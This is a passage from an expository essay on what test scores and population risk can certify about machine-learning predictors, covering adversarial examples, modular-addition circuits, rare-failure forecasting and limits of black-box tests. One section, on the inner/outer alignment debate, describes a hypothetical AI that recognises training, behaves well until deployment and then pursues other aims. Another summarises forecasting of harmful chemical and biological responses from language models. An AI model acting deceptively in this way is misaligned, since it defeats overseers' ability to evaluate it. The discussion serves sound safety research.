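The average includes only texts that can occur under $p$. If a prompt has probability zero, a model can continue it in any way without affecting its loss.

Reizinger and colleagues contrast two regimes. In the interpolation regime, the model has reached the minimum training loss, and the open question is whether it also does well on new data. In the saturation regime, a term they take from Liu and colleagues, the model has also reached the minimum test loss. Many different models can do that, and the open questions are about how models with the same test loss differ, such as in how they continue unfamiliar prompts or how easily they learn a new task.

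To show that this happens in practice, Reizinger and colleagues trained small Transformers on the strings from Yang and colleagues' example, with a's and b's for the digits and lengths of up to 256. Every such string obeys two rules: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a comes after a b. Of the 256 possible prompts of eight letters, only five can begin such a string, from aaaabbbb to aaaaaaaa. The rest have probability zero. A shorter example is abaa, which has already broken the second rule, though a model can still obey the first by adding two b's. Reizinger and colleagues call this rule extrapolation, and measured how often it happened in models trained in three ways:

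| Training | Loss on held-out strings | Continuations that equalise a's and b's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% |
| With extra examples that break the first rule on impossible prompts | 0.0223 | 0% |
| With extra examples that follow it on impossible prompts | 0.0199 | 83% |

The figure for ordinary training is an average over 20 runs, whose scores ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%. An untrained model scored zero, so the model with ordinary training had learned something the loss never rewarded. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to the inductive biases of the model and its training.

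The three losses are only approximately equal, and they happen to rank the models in the same order as rule-following does, so the table alone doesn't prove that loss and extrapolation are unrelated. That follows from the mathematics, because we could change a model's continuations of impossible prompts in any way without changing its loss at all. The experiment shows that a real network can end up at either extreme with nearly the same loss.

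Someone might object that no prompt is truly impossible in real text, since people type all sorts of things. If every text has positive probability, only one distribution reaches the minimum loss, and the model's continuations become identifiable again. But real models only get close to the minimum. Suppose two models differ only on prompts with a total probability of one in a million, and that their losses there differ by 20 nats, so that one model gives the right continuation a probability about 485 million times smaller than the other does. The expected difference in loss is

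$$10^{-6}\times 20 = 0.00002\ \text{nats}.$$

The gap between the second and third rows of the table is 120 times as large.

A model can come very close to the minimum loss on the whole population and still fail at in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. After reading that Gandhi was Indian and Jefferson was American, for example, a model may work out that the task is to name a person's nationality. Xie and colleagues proved that, for a certain family of artificial text distributions, a model that matches the distribution exactly will learn in this way if the prompt has enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues proved that for any tolerance, however small, and any long enough prompt, another model has a loss within that tolerance of the minimum and still gives the wrong answer. This second model matches the first except on texts laid out as a list of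 examples, where it makes the second-best answer slightly more probable than the best one. Long lists of this kind are very rare in the artificial text, so the change barely raises the loss. If each further example at least halves the probability of the list, then with twenty examples the increase is below 0.0000007 nats.

This proves that such a model exists, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Ordinary language models do learn in context, including small ones whose loss is well above the minimum. Reizinger and colleagues see this as a reason to study which models training tends to produce among those with similar losses.

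A perfect score on text also leaves open anything that depends on information missing from the text. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, use Wittgenstein's example of a builder who shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab." Write $M$ for the speaker's meaning, $U$ for the utterance and $C$ for the context. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the words has two parts:

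$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U).$$

The first part would remain even for a listener at the building site. The second would not, because the situation resolves it. A system that gets only the words can resolve neither, and Cheng and Cotterell prove that this limits how often it can recover the intended meaning, even if it learned perfectly from infinite text. If "Slab!" is a request half the time and a warning the other half, and only the scene shows which, nobody can do better than 50% from the word alone. The limit depends on what the input leaves out, so a transcript that described the scene would raise it.

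### The same answers by different methods

Some populations are small enough to test every input, which removes any doubt about rare or impossible ones. Modular addition is the standard example. It works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. On a clock with 59 hours there are only $59^2=3{,}481$ pairs to add. A lookup table with 3,481 entries and a program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 59 both get every pair right, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

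Neural networks trained on this task may also use different methods. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs and tried to work out their methods. Many of the networks place the 59 numbers on a circle. In the method they call the Clock, the network adds the angles of the two numbers and reads off the total. In the Pizza, it finds the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line, or slice of the pizza, the midpoint is on. This works badly when the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides, because the midpoint is then close to the centre. The networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave an accuracy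 of 32.8% and three circles gave 91.4%.

A network scores its candidate answers differently under the two methods. The right answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart the two numbers $a$ and $b$ are under the Clock, but under the Pizza it contains the factor $|\cos(\pi k(a-b)/59)|$, where the whole number $k$ describes the order of the numbers on the circle. Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network whose attention (the part of a Transformer that controls how it combines information from different inputs) they had fixed in advance. When they isolated single circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. In a network with ordinary attention, the scores depended much less on the distance. Only 34% of the one-layer networks met the strict criterion for using circles at all, and Zhong and colleagues left the others largely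 unexplained.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that these are two algorithms. They analysed whole groups of neurons together in hundreds of networks and found the flat disc typical of the Pizza in the first layer of both kinds. They also found it in the Clock network that Zhong and colleagues published, and they conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The only exception was a simpler type of network that received the two numbers side by side and formed a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of that torus.

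McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already argued that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that is in every set. McCracken and colleagues compare the variants to two programs that run the same search but store their data differently.

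Whether training produces several algorithms for this task therefore depends partly on how much detail we count as part of the algorithm. Either way, the lookup table shows that we can't infer a predictor's method from a perfect score. The networks' final answers were all correct, so the researchers in this dispute had to compare scores and internal activity instead.

Two networks with the same score below 100% may give different answers. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, a 2026 paper, compared 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same further training. The two groups ended with average accuracies of 98.6% and 98.5%, but the networks in a pair disagreed on 2.74% of their predictions. With those error rates, they could have disagreed on at most 2.9%, so the networks in a pair rarely made the same mistake. Their internal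 representations also remained measurably different.

### Does the method matter if the answers are right?

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise an objection to their own work and try to answer it. If two networks give the same output for every input they will ever receive, their users can't notice any difference, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer one method of producing them to the other, except perhaps for speed or cost.

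Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that take the position of a pixel and output its colour, so the full picture shows a network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which variants to develop further. The researchers gave a second network the same architecture and random starting weights, then trained it with stochastic gradient descent to reproduce the skull. The two pictures look identical.

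The networks are very different inside. The evolved one represents the skull's left-right symmetry from its early layers on and has separate neurons for features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained one, the skull's two sides don't match until the final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied a single weight in the evolved network, the skull would wink or its mouth would change width. Varying a single weight in the trained network distorted the picture in meaningless ways. They call this a fractured entangled representation, because the network splits one concept into pieces and mixes them with unrelated concepts.

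They answer that the method matters once somebody wants to build on the network. A network that represents symmetry once can easily produce other symmetrical faces, unlike one that has merely reproduced both halves. Reizinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues that supports the general point for language models. Liu and colleagues embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed, and found that models with the same loss before fine-tuning (further training on a new task) could differ by 10% in accuracy afterward.

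The skull is weaker evidence. Kumar and colleagues analysed only three pictures in depth, and Picbreeder's visitors had spent many generations selecting pictures whose variants looked interesting, which may be why small changes to the evolved networks produce such sensible-looking pictures. For language models, Kumar and colleagues cite GPT-3, a model from 2020, which correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but made a mistake with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. That is a difference in outputs, so anyone who cares only about behaviour could accept the example and ask for a broader test. Caring only about behaviour seems right for a network that nobody will change and that will only get inputs from the tested population. The case for it is much weaker for language models, which people routinely fine-tune and use on new kinds of prompts.

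### Would unlimited training data remove unwanted behaviour?

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued about a similar question. They distinguish outer alignment, roughly whether the training objective rewards the behaviour people want, from inner alignment, roughly whether the trained system pursues that objective. In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, John Wentworth (2020) argued that if a system does as well as possible in training and then behaves badly in use, the failure is always one of outer alignment.

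Wentworth's main example treats evolution as the training process and humans as its product. Our ancestors had no birth control pills, so a tendency to want them made no difference to how many children they had. The pills had probability zero in the training environment, so selection couldn't act on how people would respond to them. The same reasoning covers a hypothetical AI system that recognises when it is in training, behaves well until people deploy it and then pursues other aims. Such a system can have a perfect training score, so Wentworth blames the objective and the environment that produced the score.

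A commenter objected that under this definition almost every failure is an outer failure, because no training environment contains everything in the real world. Evan Hubinger, who had helped to introduce the two terms, wanted outer alignment to concern only the objective. He asked whether the objective would reward good behaviour given perfect training and infinite data, meaning all data, including the situations the system would meet in use. Under Hubinger's definition the deceptive system is an inner failure, because its bad behaviour would show up in the data and reduce its reward.

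The two sides describe different distributions. With unlimited examples from the training environment, we would know the exact population risk there, but not how the system behaves outside that environment's support, including what a deceptive system does after deployment. A perfect score on unlimited examples from the deployment environment would rule out bad behaviour there, except in situations with total probability zero. But nobody can collect such data before deployment, and collecting it would require knowing which situations to include.

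Mixing the two kinds of data helps less than one might expect. If a share $s$ of the examples comes from deployment, the risk on the mixture is

$$R_{\text{mix}}=(1-s)\,R_{\text{train}}+s\,R_{\text{deploy}}.$$

When the labels contain no noise and $R_{\text{mix}}$ is exactly zero, both risks on the right are zero, however small $s$ is. A risk close to zero guarantees much less. If one example in a thousand comes from deployment and the mixture's error rate is 0.01%, the system could still be wrong in 10% of deployment cases.

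With noisy labels, the proportions of training and deployment data in the mixture affect even the best possible predictor. Suppose that one kind of medical scan comes from a cancer patient 60% of the time in the training hospitals and 30% of the time in the hospitals that will use the predictor, and that such scans are equally common in both groups. If the predictor can't tell which hospital a scan came from, its best answer is "cancer" when deployment data make up less than a third of the mixture and "no cancer" when they make up more. Adding data in the same proportions won't change that, because the best answer depends on the proportions somebody chose.

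After the discussion, Wentworth concluded that much of the disagreement had been about terms, and restated the claim: a system is aligned if the objective is right, the system optimises it fully, and its good performance in training carries over to deployment. Unlimited data from the training environment can't guarantee that the performance will carry over.

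## How far can a finite test stand in for the whole population?

Nobody can test a predictor on uncountably many inputs, so people estimate its population risk from a finite sample. If they fix the predictor before drawing the sample, the estimate can be very good, whether the population has a million possible inputs or uncountably many. A finite sample is much weaker evidence that the predictor never makes a mistake, or that its training method would do as well with other training data.

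### A fixed predictor and fresh examples

Take a predictor $h$ whose loss is always between 0 and 1, and draw $m$ new examples independently from $P$. Schmidt (2025), in *Testing for Overfitting*, uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the average loss on these examples is likely to be from the population risk:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_m(h)-R(h)|>\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2m)}$, which is 0.0136 when $m=10{,}000$. So if a predictor gets 300 of 10,000 fresh examples wrong, we can say with 95% confidence that its risk is between 1.6% and 4.4%. The 95% means that if we repeated the procedure with many new samples, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the true risk.

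The number of possible inputs doesn't appear in the inequality, which is why a finite sample can give information about an uncountable population. But narrowing the interval to a tenth of a percentage point on each side takes about 1.8 million examples.

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover every possible error rate, so it is loose for a predictor that makes no errors. For such a predictor, we can calculate the limit directly. If the risk is $p$, the chance of no errors in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is at least 5% only when $p$ is at most $1-0.05^{1/n}$. This limit is close to $\ln 20/n$, or about $3/n$. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations can say, with 95% confidence, only that the complication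 rate is at most 3%. For a predictor with no errors in 10,000 trials, the limit is 0.03%, about 45 times tighter than Hoeffding's.

The limit never reaches zero, however large $n$ is. A predictor that errs once in 200,000 cases has a 95% chance of completing 10,000 trials without an error.

### Choosing a predictor by its score

Both calculations fail on training data. The memoriser makes no errors on its 500 training examples, so the rule of three would put its error rate below 0.6%, but its true error rate is 50% on grades spread evenly from 0 to 1. The bounds require the losses to be independent draws from one distribution, and Schmidt points out that this condition isn't met when the predictor was learned from the same examples.

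The same problem arises when somebody adjusts a predictor's settings to improve its score on held-out data. Schmidt sees little statistical difference between that and ordinary training. How much harm it does depends on how the person uses the scores.

Suppose we write down 1,000 predictors in advance, test them all on the same 10,000 examples and pick the best. We can cover all of them at once by multiplying the right-hand side of Hoeffding's inequality by 1,000, which widens the margin only from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. But that calculation doesn't cover a new predictor built from the scores. In a competition with 10,000 yes-or-no test questions, for example, a competitor who sees only overall scores could submit 1,001 predictors that answer at random. By luck, about half would score slightly above 50% and the rest slightly below. The competitor could then reverse every answer of those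 below 50% and combine all 1,001 by majority vote. The combination would score about 60% on the test set, because each score gave the competitor a little information about the correct answers, but it would still be right only half the time on new questions.

One way to keep a test set reliable through repeated use is to limit what its scores reveal. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes a method in which analysts consult the test set only through a differentially private algorithm, which uses randomness to ensure that no single example has much effect on the answers. Analysts can then base each new question on earlier answers without quickly overfitting to the test set.

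In practice, ordinary test sets have survived reuse better than the theory might suggest. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where participants repeatedly checked their progress against a public ranking while a separate test set, used only once, decided the final one. A comparison of the two rankings showed little evidence of substantial overfitting. This is good evidence about people who are trying to solve the task. It is weaker evidence about published benchmarks, since Kaggle's participants knew that the public ranking would not decide the result and had little to gain from exploiting it. (Researchers have also built new test sets for old benchmarks, but a drop in scores on those may reflect a change in the population.)

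### Errors that 20 million tests missed

When a predictor passes every test, we usually can't tell whether it is perfect or just very good. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies a task where we can, which is telling two concentric spheres apart. The spheres have radii of 1 and $R=1.3$ in 500 dimensions, and each input is equally likely to come from either one. Any decision boundary that stays between the spheres gives a perfect score. Nagarajan and Kolter later adapted this task.

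The first network trained was a ReLU network with two hidden layers, which computes a function made of straight pieces. It was trained on 50 million random points, seeing each only once, and then made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. By the rule of three, its error rate was at most 1.5 in 10 million, with 95% confidence.

Next they searched for errors deliberately. They started from a random point and moved it in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss. After each step they put the point back on its sphere, so it stayed within the support and its correct label never changed. The search found errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random starting point to the nearest error found was 0.18, and the true average may be shorter because the search can miss the nearest error. By comparison, among 10,000 random points on that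 sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

Twenty million trials can miss errors that lie close to typical points, because there are a vast number of directions away from a point in 500 dimensions and very few of them lead to an error. When Gilmer and colleagues plotted a random two-dimensional slice, the decision boundary looked nearly ideal. In a slice through two of the worst errors, however, the network misclassified the entire circle where the slice crossed the outer sphere.

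The ReLU network's true error rate is unknown, because nobody can work out the total probability of all its errors. So Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler "quadratic" network, whose hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the input $x$ into new coordinates $z$, its output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2-1,$$

and it predicts "outer sphere" when this is positive. The decision boundary is an ellipsoid. On the inner sphere the squares $z_i^2$ add up to 1, so the sum can be as large as the largest coefficient, and no point gives a wrong answer as long as every $\alpha_i$ is at most 1. On the outer sphere the squares add up to $R^2$, so the sum can be as small as $R^2$ times the smallest coefficient, and every $\alpha_i$ has to be at least $1/R^2$. The network is therefore perfect if and only if all 500 coefficients lie between $1/R^2$, about 0.59, and 1. Anyone can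 check this by reading off the coefficients, without testing a single point.

A network trained, like the ReLU network, on a stream of fresh points passed the check with all 500 coefficients in range. Another, trained repeatedly on the same million points, made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere, yet 325 of its coefficients were out of range. Gilmer and colleagues estimate its error rate at about $10^{-20}$. In a different run with a million training points, 394 coefficients were out of range and the estimated error rate was about $10^{-11}$. These estimates rely on a normal approximation, which can be far off for such rare events, so only their rough size is informative.

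A network can have wrong coefficients and still almost never give a wrong answer. In a simplified case, suppose the first coefficient is 1.2 and the other 499 are 0.8. The network misclassifies a point on the inner sphere only if more than half of the point's squared length lies along the first coordinate. A random point spreads its squared length over all 500 coordinates, with about 0.002 on each, and the probability that the first holds more than half is below $10^{-75}$. The misclassified points still have positive probability, so they would raise the exact population risk, unlike the errors at fractions in an earlier example. However, no test of practical size would reveal them.

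Even among the trained networks, some estimated error rates would be far easier to detect than others. A test that checked a billion random points per second would have a 95% chance of finding an error within five minutes if the rate were $10^{-11}$, but would need about 9,500 years to have the same chance if the rate were $10^{-20}$.

More training didn't necessarily help. Gilmer and colleagues started one quadratic network with all its coefficients in range and trained it on a million points. Its average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall as the network becomes more confident about typical points, even as some coefficients move out of range.

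### The distance to the nearest error

Researchers call errors of this kind adversarial examples: a small, deliberately chosen change to an input that the predictor gets right produces one that it gets wrong. Many had blamed them on some flaw in the network's design. Gilmer and colleagues proved that on the spheres they follow from the error rate alone, whatever the network. Let $\mu$ be the probability of an error on the inner sphere and $d$ the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, $d$ is at most of the order of

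$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. Taking this formula as the limit, as they do in their plots, gives the following distances in 500 dimensions:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Limit on the average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 |
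| 1 in $10^{20}$ | 0.41 |

The proof uses a known geometric result: among all error sets with the same probability, the one farthest from typical points is a cap, the part of the sphere beyond some height above the equator. In $n$ dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically only about $1/\sqrt n$ in size, so when $n$ is large, nearly all of the sphere's area is close to the equator. A cap that holds 1% of the area in 500 dimensions starts just 0.10 above the equator, so most points are near it, and they would be even nearer to errors arranged any other way.

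Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 trained networks, from the quadratic one to a network with eight layers and 29 million parameters. The measured distance was close to the limit in all of them. So on this task, moving the errors much farther away requires making them far rarer. Doubling the distance from 0.10 requires an error rate about 6,000 times lower. The limit does not apply to a perfect network, because it has no errors.

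Photographs and handwritten digits don't lie on spheres, so a result about spheres may not apply to them. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST digits. They constructed an artificial set of errors that had a probability of 1% but was at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The artificial errors could be so far away because the digits, unlike points on a sphere, vary much more in some directions than in others, and errors can be placed far out along a direction with more variation. A small error rate on MNIST therefore doesn't force errors to be as close to the images as the network's were. Other researchers had already made networks more robust without lowering their test error.

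The objection limits how far the theorem applies, but it doesn't affect the conclusion about testing. Making no errors on 20 million points would also be compatible with a small error rate on photographs, since the rule of three assumes nothing about geometry.

### Rare failures over a billion uses

An error rate of $10^{-20}$ hardly matters to anyone who meets only random inputs. But many systems are used so often that much higher rates, still too low for an ordinary test to detect, cause many failures. If a failure has probability $p$ on each use, the expected number in $n$ uses is $np$. A one-in-a-million failure is therefore expected about 1,000 times in a billion uses, yet a test with 1,000 random inputs has only about a 0.1% chance of finding one.

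After $m$ trials without an error, the rule of three gives an upper limit of $3/m$ on the error rate, or $3n/m$ expected failures in $n$ uses. A predictor with the ReLU network's error-free record on 20 million points could still fail 150 times in a billion uses. Lowering the limit to less than one expected failure would take more than three billion error-free trials, which is more than three times the number of uses the test was meant to stand in for.

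Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to get more information from each test query. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt might get a harmless response once and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a prompt gets an unwanted response its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both pass a test even if one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other's is one in a billion, so the test can miss an important difference.

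Their method estimates how the most dangerous prompts get worse as the number of prompts grows. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

and fit the constants $C$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test. Suppose that one prompt in 100 exceeds a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 exceeds $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. Such a prompt would get the unwanted response roughly once in 2,400 attempts, although the original test may not have produced a single bad response.

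To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely several of Anthropic's 2024 models were to produce a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the most dangerous prompt were within a factor of ten, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of using only the extremes.

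The method also did fairly well on a more realistic measure, which counted any response containing a key term from the instructions. Three times out of four, it correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

These forecasts are useful warnings, but they don't provide a guarantee as Hoeffding's inequality does. They depend on an assumption about how the extremes behave, and a test may be too small to show that behavior. Jones and colleagues checked them only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries that popular models receive. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same distribution, whereas real attackers change their prompts when old ones stop working.

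A deliberate search like the one on the spheres doesn't require such extrapolation. But Jones and colleagues point out that it may find failures too rare ever to come up in use, and may miss others because it looked for the wrong kind of input.

### Testing a predictor or the method that produced it

So far, each test has concerned one fitted predictor. A research paper often makes a broader claim, such as "logistic regression performs well on this problem", and supports it with the test score of one predictor trained on one data set. Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, separate the two claims. Write $\mathcal A$ for a learning algorithm and $\hat f_n$ for the predictor it produces from $n$ training examples. The risk of the predictor is $R(\hat f_n)$. The risk of the algorithm is the average over all the training sets it might have received:

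$$R_n(\mathcal A)=\mathbb E\big[R(\hat f_n)\big].$$

A company about to use a predictor needs to know $R(\hat f_n)$, which it can estimate from a held-out sample. Researchers who propose a new algorithm are making a claim about $R_n(\mathcal A)$, which is much harder to test. Luo and Barber consider black-box tests, in which the tester may run the algorithm any number of times, on real or invented data, and examine the resulting predictors, but can't read the algorithm's code. They require that, for every algorithm and every distribution, the chance of certifying a bad algorithm is at most some small $\alpha$.

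Suppose half of all cases are "yes" and half "no", and each input has one correct answer. We want to certify that an algorithm trained on $n = 10{,}000$ examples does better than guessing, with at most a 5% chance of certifying one that doesn't. If only about 10,000 examples are available in total, no such test can certify even a perfect algorithm more than about 10% of the time. With $N$ examples, the limit is about $5\%\times 2^{N/n}$, so a reliable test needs several times as much data as one training run.

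A valid test can certify the perfect algorithm at most 10% of the time, twice the limit for one that is no better than guessing, because an algorithm might have a hidden trigger. *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) uses this idea to prove a similar result. Suppose we change the perfect algorithm so that if one particular input $x_*$ appears in the training data, it produces a predictor that is always wrong. We also change the population slightly, giving $x_*$ just enough probability to appear in half of all training sets of 10,000. The altered algorithm is now no better than guessing on average, so a valid test may certify it at most 5% of the time. But half of the time our 10,000 examples don't include $x_*$, and the test then has exactly the same information as it would with the perfect algorithm. If it certified the perfect algorithm more than 10% of the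 time, it would certify the altered one more than 5% of the time.

Running the algorithm again on rearranged or simulated data doesn't overcome this. A nearly optimal test splits the data into separate batches, trains once on each and checks each resulting predictor on one new example. In our case, five batches without an error would be enough.

Kim and Barber studied stability, the property that leaving out one training example rarely changes the prediction for a new input by more than a small amount. Some guarantees for predictors without a held-out test set depend on it. Suppose "rarely" means at most 10% of the time, and the test is allowed to wrongly certify an unstable algorithm 10% of the time. If we have only enough data for one training run, no valid black-box test can certify a perfectly stable algorithm more than about 11% of the time. Knowing that an algorithm is moderately stable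 doesn't make its performance easier to test, either. Luo and Barber show that the same limit applies unless the algorithm is so stable that the predictors from different training sets all have nearly the same risk, in which case testing one of them is enough.

Kim and Barber's proof relies on the space of inputs or outputs being uncountable. A black-box test can generate its own data, so it might try the trigger by chance. But it can run the algorithm only countably many times, on finite data sets, so an uncountable space always contains a value that the test has zero probability of trying, and that value can serve as the trigger. The argument fails in a small finite space, because a test could try every value.

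Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, show that in practice the difficulty remains on real computers, even though they store only finitely many values. They limit the total number $B$ of training examples that the test can give the algorithm across all runs. If $B$ is small compared with the number of possible inputs, the limit on what the test can certify is nearly the same as in an infinite space. With 100 yes-or-no features there are about $10^{30}$ possible inputs, so even $10^{15}$ training examples would cover at most one in $10^{15}$ of them. Luo and Barber conclude that, when data are limited, exhaustive search is essentially the only way to certify stability without assumptions. Such a search, already impossible in principle when the space is uncountable, is also impossible in practice when the space is finite but large.

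After training a disappointing predictor, someone may want to know whether the same class contains a better one. Müller, Luo and Barber (2025) prove in *Are all models wrong?* that data often can't rule out a perfect one. Suppose we have 1,000 examples and the class is rich enough to fit any 100 million. We can't reliably distinguish the real population from a list of 100 million examples drawn from it, because 1,000 random draws from the list would include a repeat only about 0.5% of the time. Some predictor in the class fits the whole list perfectly. So a method that wrongly rules out a perfect predictor at most 5% of the time, whatever the population, can rule one out at most 5.5% of the time even when the class contains none.

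### Certifying every case

A claim such as "this model can add" seems to be about every sum, but a test on random examples only estimates how often the model is right. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* when a finite test can support claims about a whole family of tasks.

One set of tests can sometimes measure a model's average performance on many populations at once. If $m$ populations have nothing in common, estimating the model's risk on each to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $m/\varepsilon^2$ tests, as if we had tested them separately. If they overlap, we can sample from a shared distribution and reweight the results to match each population. For example, if each population is spread evenly over a different half of the same pool of inputs, the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of $m$. The method requires knowing how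 likely each input is in each population, which is hard to know for real users or hospitals.

Claims about every case are harder to certify. Wu and colleagues consider a model that receives $n$ bits and fails on an unknown number of the $2^n$ possible inputs. An evaluator may choose up to $T$ inputs, each in the light of earlier results, and then has to estimate the number of failures to within $M$. They prove that if

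$$T(2M+1)\le 2^{n-2},$$

no evaluator can do this with a success rate of two-thirds for every model, even if all the models are quite simple.

The proof compares a model that never fails with one that fails on a randomly placed block of $2M+1$ consecutive inputs. The evaluator has at most a one-in-four chance of testing an input in the block. If no test falls in the block, both models give the same results, and no single estimate of the number of failures is within $M$ of both zero and $2M+1$. With 64-bit inputs, two quadrillion well-chosen tests are not enough to reliably distinguish a perfect model from one with 2,001 failures.

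Those failures make up only about one input in $10^{16}$, so it could be reasonable to ignore them when testing average performance. They matter if the claim is that the model follows a rule without exception, or if somebody might look for the exceptions. Simplicity doesn't rule out such failures, because a model that has them can be almost as simple as one that doesn't. A program needs only two comparisons to check whether an input falls inside the block.

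A test can show that a model is perfect when we know enough about the model's form. Wu and colleagues use the example of parity functions, which compute whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. If the model and the correct rule are both parity functions, they either agree on every input or disagree on exactly half. A wrong model therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 random tests, so passing them is strong evidence that the model is right on all $2^n$ $n$-bit inputs.

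The quadratic network on the spheres also has a helpful form: before the rotation, its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of all products of two coordinates, with 125,251 unknown numbers in total. If an evaluator knows this and can see the output, not just the predicted sphere, then 125,251 well-chosen inputs are enough to determine the whole function and check that it is perfect, which twenty million random points couldn't do. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for an ordinary ReLU network or a Transformer. Wu and colleagues expect their impossibility result to extend to such networks, but they have proved it only for Boolean circuits.

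## Does the idealised population exist?

The population risk is an average over a distribution $P$, so its meaning depends on what $P$ describes. In the two-spheres task, $P$ was a rule that Gilmer and colleagues programmed, and anyone can draw new points from it. Nobody has written such a rule for borrowers or students, so when a bank estimates the "true" error rate of a loan-default predictor, it isn't obvious which distribution that rate is an average over.

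### What the distribution can refer to

The idealised population exists most clearly when the data come from a defined random process, such as a simulator. A roulette wheel comes close, although its results follow from physics. The mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon once beat casinos with hand-made devices, but without one, extra information about the wheel hardly improves a player's odds. Because of this stability, Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, accept that a distribution is a useful idealisation for gambling devices.

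A finite real population is a definite set of things or people, like one of Deming's boxes of bolts. Puts and colleagues stress that the number of defective bolts in a box involves no probability. Probability applies only if an inspector picks bolts at random. If every member of a finite population counts equally, each has positive measure, so a perfect score means the predictor makes no mistakes.

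The uncountable test set belongs to an imagined infinite population. Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, described how statisticians construct a "hypothetical infinite population" and treat their data as a random sample from it. On this view, a one-in-six chance of throwing a five is a claim about an infinite number of throws with the die in its original condition. It doesn't mean that six million throws will give exactly a million fives, or that the die will never wear out. A smooth curve of exam grades requires infinitely many possible grades as well as infinitely many students.

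Fisher saw nothing false in treating independent measurements as a random sample of everything that the same causal conditions would produce. This leaves the question "Of what population is this a random sample?" In *Theory of statistical estimation* (1925), Fisher conceded that the infinite population still needed a more precise logical definition, but did not doubt its practical value.

We know roughly what it means to keep the conditions the same when rolling a die. But a borrower's conditions include the economy, the bank's rules and the borrower's health, and it's unclear which of these we should hold fixed.

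### Two defaults among three borrowers

Höltgen and Williamson argue that no true data-generating distribution exists in social settings and that people shouldn't assume one even as an idealisation. They start with the most concrete candidate, everyone in the country over 10 or 20 years. A data set of thousands of people would then be a sample from a real population of millions.

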